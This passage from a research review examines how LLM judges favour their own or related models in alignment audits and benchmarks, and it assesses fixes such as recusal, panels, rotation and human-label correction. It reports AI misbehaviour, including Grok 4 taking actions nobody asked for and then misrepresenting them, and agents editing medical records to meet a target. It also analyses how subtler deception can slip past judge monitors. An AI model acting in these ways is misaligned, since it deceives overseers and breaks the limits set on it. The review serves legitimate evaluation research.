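Bloom's other check comes closer to a gold label. The researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 or Sonnet 3.7 to show one of ten traits, hid the instruction from the judge, and tested whether Bloom could distinguish the altered model from the normal one. It could for every trait except self-promotion, which the normal model showed about as often. So a Claude judge can detect misbehavior in Claude models when the misbehavior is fairly strong. Repeating the test with GPT and Gemini models given the same instructions would show whether the judge detects misbehavior equally well in other developers' models.

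### Models asked to judge their own work

One of Bloom's four behaviors is self-preference. The model being tested sees several poems, code snippets or research abstracts, learns that one of them is its own, and has to pick the best. Among four Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 favored itself least, which matches an earlier Anthropic result. Sonnet 4 favored itself less when the researchers gave it more room to reason, with the biggest drop between medium and high reasoning effort. This was because it more often recognized the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option, not because it spread its choices more evenly.

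The test counts every choice of the model's own option as bias, whatever reason the model gives. An unbiased model choosing among three equally good options would pick its own a third of the time, so the rates are useful for comparing models but don't measure how biased each one is. The comparison is also somewhat fragile. Opus 4.1 was both the evaluator and one of the four contestants, and the order of the other three models changed with the evaluator's reasoning effort. Kendall's W, which is 1 when rankings are identical, was only 0.38 across effort levels.

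A model can only decline if it knows which option is its own. Anthropic has also tested whether that knowledge affects grades by having Claude models rate transcripts with and without being told that Claude wrote them. *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the label raised the ratings given by Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 by less than 0.2 points out of 10. Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favoritism, and Sonnet 4.6 fell in between. The effect on Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 is smaller than the 0.43 points out of 7 that Chae and colleagues found for the word "own", but both tests measured only the effect of the label.

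### Petri's auditors and judges

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, searches more broadly than Bloom. A researcher describes a scenario in a few sentences, and an auditor model then talks to the model being tested, inventing users, tools and documents as it goes. The auditor can also rewind the conversation to try something else. A judge model scores the transcript on qualities such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In the first tests, which covered 14 models and 111 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score, slightly ahead of GPT-5.

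Anthropic used other developers' models as well as Claude to judge such comparisons. The comparison script in Petri's code, reproduced in *Introduction to automated AI security auditing framework petri*, lists five judges: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and OpenAI's o4-mini. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 each audited every contestant on 181 scenarios, producing 362 transcripts per contestant. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 then scored every transcript, giving 1,086 scores per contestant.

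Averaging the three judges' scores reduces family bias but doesn't remove it. If every judge favors models from its own family by the same amount, a Claude, GPT or Gemini model keeps a third of that bonus in the Petri 2.0 average. This doesn't change how the three families rank against each other, but it raises all of them relative to Grok or Kimi. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the strongest results, and each had a model from its own family among the judges and another among the auditors. The charts show only the average of the three judges, so readers can't check how each judge scored its own family. Grok 4's high deception score has other support, because Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts and found that it often took actions nobody had asked for and then misrepresented them.

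Anthropic has since handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, so that people will see the tool's results as "neutral and credible". Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* names the UK AI Security Institute's red team as a partner in the work. After the transfer, whoever runs an audit still has to choose a judge.

A conflict of interest can remain even when companies test each other's models. Anthropic adapted its auditing agents for a 2025 exercise with OpenAI to compare different developers' models head to head. When a rival runs the tests, a developer no longer controls its own results. But if the rival uses a judge from its own model family, the judge still has a tie to one of the companies being compared.

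### Audits in Claude's system cards

Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic reports these assessments in system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of the method, describes 2,300 sessions per model, drawn from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. An investigator model probes the model being assessed, and "a separate judge model" scores it on roughly 30 qualities. The judge is separate from the investigator but not necessarily independent of Claude.

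Anthropic calls Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on this audit, ahead of Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. A Claude judge's general bias toward Claude models would matter little to this ranking, because it would raise all four scores. The newest model also doesn't always score best. According to its card, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse on overall misaligned behavior.

When comparing models from the same family, a judge's blind spot is a bigger problem than its bias toward that family. In the earlier example, a judge that missed 60% of a model's deceptions reported a rate of 0.8% instead of 2%. If a new model deceives just as often but more subtly, and the judge misses 80% of its deceptions, the reported rate is 0.4%, and deception appears to have fallen by half. A judge trained in much the same way as the new model might be especially prone to this error.

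One of Anthropic's cards also has a section titled "Claude's review of this assessment". A Claude model may well spot gaps in the assessment, but it can't be an outside check on a judge with the same training.

### A second grader for political bias

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) includes the clearest published comparison of a developer's own grader with a rival's. Six models answered 1,350 pairs of requests for help, with the two requests in each pair coming from opposite political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether the two answers in each pair were similarly helpful. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%.

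These scores show no strong favoritism, since the Claude grader scored two rivals slightly higher than both Claude models. GPT-5's lower score is harder to interpret because the Claude models ran with a system prompt telling them to be even-handed, and GPT-5 ran without one.

Anthropic then had GPT-5 regrade the answers to 250 prompts. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of the pairs, and Opus 4.1 agreed with it on 94%. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time. But most answers are even-handed, so two graders will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.55 for GPT-5 and 0.76 for Opus 4.1, according to Anthropic's technical notes for the test, *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*. If these figures cover the same verdicts as the percentages, chance alone would have produced about 82% agreement between GPT-5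 and Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic makes a similar point about the imbalance and considers the human figure a better comparison.

The overall scores from Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.86 across the six contestants, compared with more than 0.99 for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. Llama 4 scored so far below the other five that these correlations depend heavily on how the graders scored it, and it is also the model on which Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 differed most. According to the appendix to *Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite but never did what the user asked, or in which one side got the better argument, while Claude failed such pairs.

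Neither grader is related to Llama, so this was a disagreement about what even-handedness requires. It could still favor Claude, because Anthropic trains Claude to give opposing views equal depth and quality, and the Claude grader puts more weight on that. The tested model and its grader may therefore share a standard. Anthropic still runs the test before each launch, and in 2026 it reported scores of 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6.

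### Judges that disagree about what is safe

Standards can differ much more than this. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer about 350 prompts and asked six judges whether each answer was safe. Pairs of judges agreed 92% of the time on prompts about violence, crime and similar subjects (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.60), but 74% of the time on automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance (alpha of −0.04, no better than chance).

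Much of the disagreement came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which rated most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all. Using Haiku rather than one of the other five models to grade a benchmark of financial advice could therefore affect the scores far more than any ordinary bonus a grader gives to models from its own family.

GPT-4o mini was also one of the judges, and it apparently rated all its own advice answers safe in all six languages tested. This doesn't by itself show extreme self-preference, because three models unrelated to GPT-4o mini (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Cohere's Command-A) were almost as uniform in their verdicts.

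Judges agree more closely on some kinds of misbehavior than on others, and agreement also depends on which models are judging. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) used Petri with three judges from different Chinese developers. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 ranked transcripts very similarly for harmful compliance, sycophancy and reward hacking (gaming a task's scoring), with correlations of 0.88 to 0.92. MiniMax M2.5 agreed with them less, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.73. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 mini scored 100 answers for alignment, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.60. GPT-4.1 mini gave 81% of the answers either 0 or 10, while Haiku gave 39% of them one of those scores. The average gap between the study's two groups of models was 1.04 points with Haiku as judge and 0.54 with GPT-4.1 mini.

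Because judges use the scale so differently, a study of favoritism has to adjust for each judge's general leniency, as *Play Favorites* did for answer quality.

### Family leniency in crisis support

Very few studies have done this for anything close to an alignment grade. Two of them examine how chatbots treat people in distress, and their results seem to conflict.

In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) had GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 3,000 messages to simulated users, some of them in crisis, and then had all three models grade every message from 0 to 5. Gemini scored its own messages 0.99 points higher than the other two judges did. GPT and Claude scored theirs 0.12 points lower than the other judges did, which Keeman and Keeman call mild self-criticism.

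The paper notes that Gemini was also the most lenient judge overall and Claude the strictest, but it doesn't subtract these overall differences from the self-preference figures. Readers can do so using the published averages. The table shows how far each judge's scores were above or below the average of the other two.

| Judge | On its own messages | On the other models' messages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
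| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.99 | +0.56 | +0.43 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.12 | −0.04 | −0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.12 | −0.89 | +0.77 |

By this measure, Claude favored itself the most. It scored the other models' messages much lower than the other judges did, but scored its own hardly any lower. That isn't solid evidence of favoritism either. Claude gave Gemini's messages an average of only 2.68, so a strong dislike of Gemini's style would produce much the same pattern. Judges also have less room to differ when scores are near the top of the scale.

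A psychologist's ratings of 173 messages provide weak evidence that Gemini's leniency is a real error. Gemini scored the handling of crises 1.89 points higher than the psychologist did, but there was only one psychologist, who had also helped design the test.

*DistressBench* (2026) includes the adjustment from the start and covers more contestants. Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3.1 Pro each graded 25 models on crisis support. Maverick scored itself much higher than the other judges did, but it scored every model leniently and ranked itself last of the 25. After the researchers adjusted for each judge's overall leniency and each contestant's overall quality, the judges' scores for themselves differed from expectation by +0.012 for Claude, −0.009 for Maverick and −0.004 for Gemini. Some of the scores they gave unrelated models differed by as much as 0.058, so these differences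 are well within the noise.

### Family leniency on deception and rule-breaking

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) comes closest to the grades developers publish. It tests 24 models on 904 scenarios covering honesty, manipulation, scheming and similar behaviors, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first with 4.66 out of 5, and the judge itself came second with 4.65, ahead of GPT-5.2 at 4.53.

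Petrova and Burden also had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro grade about 450 of the transcripts. The Claude judge scored Claude models 0.34 points higher than other models. The gap was 0.39 points with GPT-5.2 as the judge and 0.35 with Gemini, so the outside judges' scores, if anything, favored Claude slightly more. After adjusting for how widely each judge spreads its scores, they report a remaining bias of 0.01 points.

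This is the best evidence so far that a Claude judge doesn't inflate Claude's alignment scores, but it is less precise than 0.01 suggests. If Claude models produced an eighth of the transcripts, matching their share of the contestants, the margin of error would be about a quarter of a point, which is larger than the judge's 0.12-point lead over GPT-5.2 on the leaderboard. The comparison also can't detect mistakes that all three judges make. On fifty transcripts that people also scored, the Claude judge's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the human scores, but the judge and the people seldom identified the same failures, with agreement of only 0.11 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

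Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, tested whether agents cheat to meet a target. In one scenario, a clinical trial needs 50 eligible patients and only 30 qualify, but the agent can edit the medical records. Four of the 12 models tested also served as judges. The table compares how many of its own runs each judge flagged as misaligned with how many of those runs a majority of the other three judges flagged. The last column shows how much more often each judge flagged other models' runs than the other three judges did, in percentage points.

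| Judge | Its own runs | Flagged by the others | Flagged by itself | Strictness toward other contestants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 17 | 15 | +4.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 78 | 49 | 46 | +3.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80 | 35 | 31 | −1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |

GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 graded other contestants more strictly than the other judges did, and themselves more leniently. This pattern is consistent with self-preference, but the differences on their own runs amount to only two and three verdicts, respectively.

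Li, Fung and colleagues exclude each judge's verdicts on itself from their main results. Including them would change the outcome of 6 of the 318 runs, each time from misaligned to safe. They take this consistent direction as confirmation of self-preference, but the scoring rule explains most of it. A run's score is the median of its judges' scores, and when four judges split evenly, the median usually counts as safe. Excluding a lenient judge then changes the outcome to misaligned, while excluding a strict one usually changes nothing, so nearly all changes go in the same direction. The four judges split evenly on 3.5% of all runs. At that rate, about 11 of the 318 runs would be even splits, and an unbiased judge would be on the lenient side in five or six of them.

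Claude Opus 4.7's row has a different problem, which is that none of the judges found a misaligned run. When a model rarely misbehaves, researchers have almost no chance to see whether it would excuse its own misbehavior. They could create test cases, as Bloom's developers did, by instructing Claude to falsify the patient records in some runs, and then check which judges notice.

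## Which changes to the protocol reduce the bias

Some fixes remove a related judge from the evaluation, while others dilute its vote or correct its verdicts afterward. Most leave part of the bias in place. Recusal and correction from human labels can make a ranking worse if done carelessly.

### Recusal

Recusal bars a judge from grading itself or any model in its family. This prevents the judge from inflating those scores wherever the relationships between models are known, but often they aren't.

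In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) used a judge unrelated to the models they tested. They sent 370 harmful requests, in five wordings each, to five models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 decided whether each response gave usable help. GPT-4o then regraded 250 responses and agreed with Claude on 95.2% of them. Much of that agreement could be chance because most responses were safe. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.67. A human annotator who labeled 185 responses agreed with Claude more closely, with a kappa of 0.86.

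The second judge, GPT-4o, was also one of the five contestants, so it broke the recusal rule that the first judge followed. Comparing the two judges could have provided a small test of recusal, but the paper reports only their overall agreement. The regraded sample also included only about 100 responses from OpenAI models, and perhaps seven of those were unsafe, too few to show whether GPT-4o graded them leniently.

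No published trial seems to have run the same evaluation both with recusal and without it. DeShong and colleagues use a suitable design, in which three related judges and two unrelated ones score the same 1,200 responses, but they have no expert grades to show which scores are right. In the rule-breaking tests by Li, Fung and colleagues, letting judges grade themselves would have changed only a few results, and the scoring rule could explain most of those changes.

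The medical rankings in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* allow a rough comparison after the fact. Each contestant's average rank combines eight verdicts, one of them its own, so removing that verdict gives

rank without its own verdict = average rank + self-preference / 8

GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers 2.94 places higher than the other judges did. Its average rank would worsen from 4.30 to 4.67, behind Claude Sonnet 5, whose average would go from 4.39 to 4.47. No other contestants would swap positions.

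Barring judges from grading their own answers leaves much of the bias in place, because judges also favor answers from other models in their family. Judges in the same study ranked the two answers from their own family an average of 1.27 places higher than unrelated judges did. The average self-preference of 1.22 places compares each judge with all seven others, including its sibling. Together, these averages imply that judges raised their own answers by about 1.4 places and their sibling's by about 1.2. Awuni and colleagues also found their family bonus of 6.7 percentage points even though no judge graded itself.

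Awuni and colleagues also measured how much the choice of judges affects results. When one judge shared a family with one of the two contestants, the result differed from that of a balanced four-family panel in 18.5% of comparisons. Removing one family from the balanced panel changed the result in 2.2% to 13.4% of comparisons. These figures include all differences between judges, such as a habit of choosing the first answer, so family bias accounts for only part of them.

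For recusal to work in a ranking, the experimenter would have to remove the judge's own answer from the list before the judge ranks the rest. A judge that moves its own answer up three places pushes three rivals down one place each, and deleting its verdict on itself afterward leaves those rivals where they are.

### When recusal penalizes a contestant

If each judge skips only its own contestant, the contestants no longer face the same judges. A lenient judge then raises the scores of every contestant except its own.

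In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five models answered the MT-Bench questions and graded one another from 1 to 10. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge, at 0.77 points above the average, and GPT-5.2 was the strictest, at 0.66 points below it. The table shows the top three contestants, with averages calculated from the published scores.

| Contestant | All five judges | Without its own verdict | Without its own verdict, adjusted for strictness |
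|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.75 | 8.47 | 8.66 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.72 | 8.73 | 8.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.61 | 8.64 | 8.53 |

Simple recusal drops Gemini from first place to third, mostly because Gemini grades everyone generously. Subtracting each judge's average strictness restores the original order. It also widens Gemini's lead over GPT-5.2 from 0.03 to 0.10 points, because GPT-5.2 favored itself more than Gemini favored itself after adjusting for strictness. Evaluations that use recusal with numerical scores need this adjustment. The alternative is to use only judges unrelated to every contestant.

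### Panels

A panel still includes the related judge, but the others can outvote it. Pombal and colleagues credit the idea to *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga et al., 2024), which proposed using several models instead of a single judge.

Suppose an answer fails a criterion, and four unrelated judges each wrongly pass it 20% of the time, independently. The fifth judge wrote the answer and passes it 38% of the time, compared with 2% if it had no bias. Under majority vote, the fifth verdict changes the result only when the other four split evenly, which happens 15.4% of the time. The extra 36 points of leniency add about 5.5 points to the panel's false-pass rate. If the panel averaged the verdicts instead, the leniency would raise the average by a fifth of 36 points, or 7.2 points.

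Arena-Hard-Auto is an early example of using two judges. GPT-4 Turbo alone tilted slightly toward GPT models and away from Claude models, and adding Gemini 1.5 Pro reversed this. The comparison covered only nine models, so it is weak evidence that the second judge removed a bias. One judge costs about $20 per contestant, according to Li, Chiang and colleagues, and a second at a similar price would double that.

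In a larger test, Pombal and colleagues took the majority vote of five judges from different families and recalculated the self-preference ratio for each member's output. A ratio of 1 means no bias.

| Member | IFEval, judging alone | IFEval, panel | Code, judging alone | Code, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 1.10 | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 0.97 | 1.34 | 0.48 |
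| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 1.19 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

On code, the panel significantly lowered the ratio for every member except Qwen3 235B. On IFEval's simple instructions, none of the changes was statistically significant, though there was less bias to remove.

The 4.18 that remains for GPT-5 may reflect more than leftover bias, because GPT-5's failures are harder to spot than most, and even a panel with no GPT model on it might pass more of them. Similarly, the ratios of 0.41 and 0.48 for Gemma and Maverick probably mean that their failures are unusually easy to catch, since nothing suggests that the panel is biased against those two models.

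Shared mistakes also limit how much a panel of judges can reduce bias. Pombal and colleagues looked at criteria that every contestant had failed, where a judge's only possible error is to pass a failure. The five judges agreed more often than they would by chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.31 on IFEval and 0.15 on code, so they were passing some of the same failures.

A standard formula shows how quickly this limits the benefit of adding judges. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, a panel of k judges reduces random error about as well as

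k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. Kohli measured a correlation of about 0.4 between judges from different families. At that level, five judges are worth 1.9 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.5.

The evidence is less clear on which judges to choose. Pombal and colleagues say that accurate judges contribute most to reducing bias, followed by diversity of model families, but the analysis they cite doesn't show this. For each of the 2,497 possible panels of two to six judges, it predicts the average self-preference ratio of the members judging alone, without calculating how the panel would vote. Panels with more accurate members also tended to have more biased members. GPT-5, the most accurate judge on code and by far the most biased by this measure, probably accounts for much of that result.

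### Dropping criteria on which judges disagree

Disagreement within a panel can also help identify the criteria most exposed to bias. Pombal and colleagues had twelve judges grade IFEval, and average self-preference fell when they removed the criteria on which pairs of judges agreed least. This makes sense because a judge that marks its own failed output as passing will usually disagree with judges that didn't produce that output.

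Dropping the criteria on which judges disagree can introduce a new distortion, because strong models tend to fail in ways that are hard to judge, as GPT-5 did on code. Suppose two models each fail 20 of 100 criteria, and judges disagree about 13 of the first model's failures and 4 of the second's. If the filter drops those 17 criteria for both models, the first scores 92% and the second 81%, though both met 80 of the original 100.

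The filter also keeps any failure that all the judges miss. It could remove much of an alignment test, because judges often disagree about what counts as safe. Sending the disputed criteria to human graders would avoid both the distortion and the loss of material, but would take more human work.

### Rotating the judges

Running five judges on every answer takes five times as many calls as running one. CyclicJudge, a method proposed by Zhu and colleagues, assigns each question to one judge, switching to the next judge with each new question. With 80 questions and five judges, each judge grades 16 of a contestant's answers, and the total stays at 80 calls.

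The argument for rotation starts by dividing a contestant's score on one answer into parts:

score = average + question effect + answer effect + judge offset + residual

The question effect reflects how well the contestant handles that question, and the answer effect reflects luck in the writing. The judge offset is how far a judge's scores for this contestant lie above or below the panel's average, and the residual covers everything else. If one judge, picked at random from the panel, grades one answer to each of n questions, the variance of the contestant's final score is

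(v_question + v_answer + v_residual) / n + v_judge

Adding questions shrinks the first term but not the second, which comes from the choice of judge. For GPT-5.2 on MT-Bench, the first term is 0.016 and the second is 0.339, or about 95% of the variance, so doubling the number of questions would barely help. Rotating the judges removes the second term, because the five judges' offsets add up to zero when each grades equally often.

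Zhu and colleagues compared four ways of using five judge calls per question. They repeatedly sampled from a full set of verdicts and checked how often the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice. The variances below are calculated from their estimates for GPT-5.2 and exclude the question effect, which is the same in every row.

| Use of five calls per question | Variance | Different top model |
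|---|---|---|
| One judge grades five answers | 0.3406 | 51% |
| A random judge for each of five answers | 0.0024 | 33% |
| All five judges grade one answer | 0.0024 | 27% |
| The five judges take turns on five answers | 0.0016 | 20% |

Rotation does best because it uses every judge equally and still samples five different answers. On MindEval, a test of mental health support, using a single judge changed which model ranked first 20% of the time, and the other three methods never did.

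This is good evidence that rotation reproduces a panel's ranking with fewer judgments, but the panel's ranking may itself be biased because the five judges were also the five contestants. Calculations from the published averages, adjusted for strictness and overall quality, show that GPT-5.2 scored itself about 0.6 points too high, and Gemini and Claude scored themselves 0.3 to 0.4 points too high. Rotation leaves about a fifth of such a bonus in the final score, as does averaging the full panel. For GPT-5.2 that is about 0.12 points, four times the gap between first and second place.

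Skipping the related judge in each rotation would remove the bonus but bring back unequal strictness. The cost advantage also shrinks if the judges differ in price, because the most expensive model grades as many answers as the cheapest.

### Instructions and calibration

Telling a judge to be fair costs almost nothing, and it seems to accomplish about as much. Li and colleagues tested five fixes for preference leakage, using human-labeled comparisons and GPT-4 as the judge. They measured the result as

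error bias = share of the rival's deserved wins that the judge gave to the favored side − share of the favored side's deserved wins that it gave to the rival

A judge whose errors fall equally on both sides scores zero.

| Method | What changes | Error bias |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 17.8 |
| Warning | The prompt tells the judge to avoid self-preference | 18.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | The judge explains its reasoning before the verdict | 15.6 |
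| Paraphrase | The text is reworded before judging | 18.7 |
| Auto-calibration | One correction shifts all the verdicts | 20.7 |
| Contextual calibration | The correction depends on similar comparisons | 7.3 |

The small differences among the first four rows could easily be noise, since the paper gives no margins of error. Other results suggest that reasoning isn't a dependable fix. When Pombal and colleagues raised GPT-5's reasoning effort on IFEval from low to high, its self-preference ratio fell from 1.71 to 1.60, a change well within the margin of error. Having the judge solve a math problem before grading works better, but not for mistakes the judge would make itself.

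Paraphrasing had no effect here, but Li and colleagues cut leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini almost in half by removing style from the students' answers. The results could differ because the second experiment targeted one feature of the text, or because it compared two judges with each other rather than one judge with people.

Both calibration methods estimate the judge's bias from a separate set of comparisons and adjust new verdicts to offset it. Auto-calibration applies the same correction to every verdict and apparently moved votes in the wrong direction. Contextual calibration estimates the bias from comparisons similar to the new one, which makes sense if a judge favors a related model's essays but not that model's math.

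The drop from 17.8 to 7.3 is the largest in the table, but it may exaggerate the improvement. Error bias, like the measure Wataoka and colleagues used, can make a fair judge look biased, so part of what calibration removed may have been correct judgment. The results don't include overall accuracy before and after calibration, which would help settle this.

Deleting labels that name the author removes only the bias those labels cause. Steering the judge's activations reversed many deserved votes along with the undeserved ones.

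### Pulling judges toward their consensus

Recalibration can also use the other judges as its standard. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, had ten models answer 500 Arena-Hard prompts and judge one another, for a total of 450,000 verdicts. They then calculated Elo ratings, a system from chess, separately for each judge. After each comparison,

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

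where K controls how much a single comparison counts. UDA trains a small neural network to choose K and to replace each win or loss with a probability. The network sees numerical summaries of the two answers and of the judge's own answer to the same prompt, so it can discount a vote for an answer that resembles the judge's. Its training target is the average rating across all ten judges, with no human labels.

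Zhang and colleagues then tested the trained network on 100 new prompts with human labels. Without the adjustment, the judges' ratings of themselves ranged from 21% below to 56% above those the other judges gave them. With it, the range was 15% below to 4% above. The narrower range is weak evidence of accuracy, because the training pushes every judge toward the others. The human labels are a better test, and the average judge's correlation with the human scores rose from 0.65 to 0.81.

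The plain average of the ten judges did better than UDA, with a correlation of 0.89, so averaging is the better choice for anyone who can run all ten. UDA would be useful mainly to someone who trains the network once and then relies on a single judge.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a version without information about the judge's own answer. With this version, the judges agreed with one another even more closely, but their correlation with human scores fell to 0.51, lower than with no adjustment. Greater agreement among judges is therefore not enough to show that a fix has worked.

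### Correcting scores with human labels

With enough human labels, an evaluator can estimate how often a judge errs and correct the final score for those errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adapts a 1978 formula for imperfect medical tests for this correction.

Let θ be the true share of good answers. The judge's sensitivity, q₁, is the share of good answers that it passes, and its specificity, q₀, is the share of bad answers that it fails. The answers that the judge passes are either good ones it graded correctly or bad ones it missed:

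observed pass rate = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀)

Solving for θ gives the corrected rate:

θ = (observed pass rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% passes 60% of a contestant's answers. The pass rate corrected for the judge's errors is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.3 / 0.6, or 50%. This judge would overrate any contestant whose true rate is below 75% and underrate any contestant above it. An imperfect judge pulls scores toward a middle value even when its error rates are the same for every contestant.

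The judge's error rates have to be estimated from answers that both the judge and people have graded. If the judge favors itself, they have to be estimated separately for each contestant. Suppose the judge is one of two contestants, both of which deserve a score of 50%. It passes 90% of the good answers from either one, but it catches 70% of its rival's bad answers and only 50% of its own. Pooling the labels gives an average specificity (the share of bad answers caught) of 60%.

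| Contestant | True rate | Observed | Corrected with pooled error rates | Corrected with its own error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival | 50% | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| The judge itself | 50% | 70% | 60% | 50% |

The pooled correction doubles the unfair gap from 10 points to 20. The formula divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is less than 1 for any imperfect judge, so it magnifies any difference the pooled rates don't account for.

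Separate error rates require more labels. When the test set is very large, almost all the uncertainty comes from the labeled answers:

standard error = √[(1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀) / m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁) / m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good answers that people have labeled. With 100 of each, the margin of error is about 9 points for the rival's corrected rate and about 14 for the judge's own. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling a small pilot sample first and then collecting more of whichever kind of answer adds most to the uncertainty, but in this example that would barely narrow the margin.

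If people graded 200 randomly chosen answers from the rival and no judge were used, the margin of error would be about 7 points. Adding an accurate judge, with a sensitivity and specificity of 95%, and using the same 200 labels to correct its scores would reduce the margin to about 3 points. The correction therefore helps least when the judge is badly biased, which is when it is most needed.

Reusing old labels would save money, but the judge's error rates may change with each new contestant. The formula still works if a new contestant is right more or less often than the labeled ones, as long as the judge makes each type of error at the same rate. A new model whose mistakes are subtler, or whose style the judge prefers, would change those rates.

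For numerical scores, *Play Favorites* proposes subtracting the self-bias and family bias that its regression estimates. In its simulated example, subtracting the self-bias of 0.25 lowers the judge's score for its own answer from 0.65 to 0.40, the same score it gave an equally good rival answer. The estimates depend on reference scores from people or from an independent judge, so errors in those scores carry over into the correction.

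Rare alignment failures are the hardest case. Suppose a model deceives in 2% of transcripts, and the judge catches 40% of those but also flags 1% of honest transcripts. Even if the detection rate were known exactly and the false positive rate were estimated from 1,000 labeled honest transcripts, the corrected deception rate would have a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points, nearly as large as the rate itself. The labels may also be wrong, because people can miss subtle deception too. Instructing a model to deceive in selected transcripts would remove doubt about the labels, but a judge may catch staged deception more easily than real deception.

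### Comparing the fixes

Apart from the safety study by Zhou and colleagues, nearly all the tests above measured answer quality, so the evidence ratings in this table apply mainly to answer quality.

| Fix | Overlap it addresses | Cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recusal from self-grading | The judge is a contestant | Fewer verdicts per contestant | Moderate; bias toward relatives remains |
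| Recusal across the family | The judge is a contestant or a known relative of one | Fewer eligible judges, and an adjustment for strictness | Strong in principle, but no direct trial |
| Panel from several families | Any tie that only some of the judges have | One call per judge for each answer | Moderate; a large reduction on code, unclear on simple instructions |
| Agreement filter | Ties that make one judge disagree with others | Several judges, and fewer criteria | Weak; one benchmark, and it may favor strong models |
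| Rotation | The same ties as a panel | About the same as one judge | Strong for matching a panel's ranking, but no better than the panel at removing bias |
| Warning or step-by-step reasoning | The judge is a contestant or wrote its training data | Very low | Little sign of a benefit |
| Contextual calibration | The judge is a contestant or wrote its training data | A set of similar comparisons | Weak; one test with a flawed measure |
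| Recalibration by consensus | The judge is a contestant | Many judges and a training run | Weak; plain averaging did better |
| Correction from human labels | Any, including undisclosed ties and shared mistakes | Often hundreds of labels per contestant | Strong mathematically, if the labels are right and each contestant has its own error rates |
| Removing author labels | The judge knows which answer is its own | Very low | Strong for the label's effect, but most self-preference doesn't need a label |
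| Unrelated reference model | The judge is the reference model | New comparisons for every contestant | Weak; the reference's strength seems to matter more |
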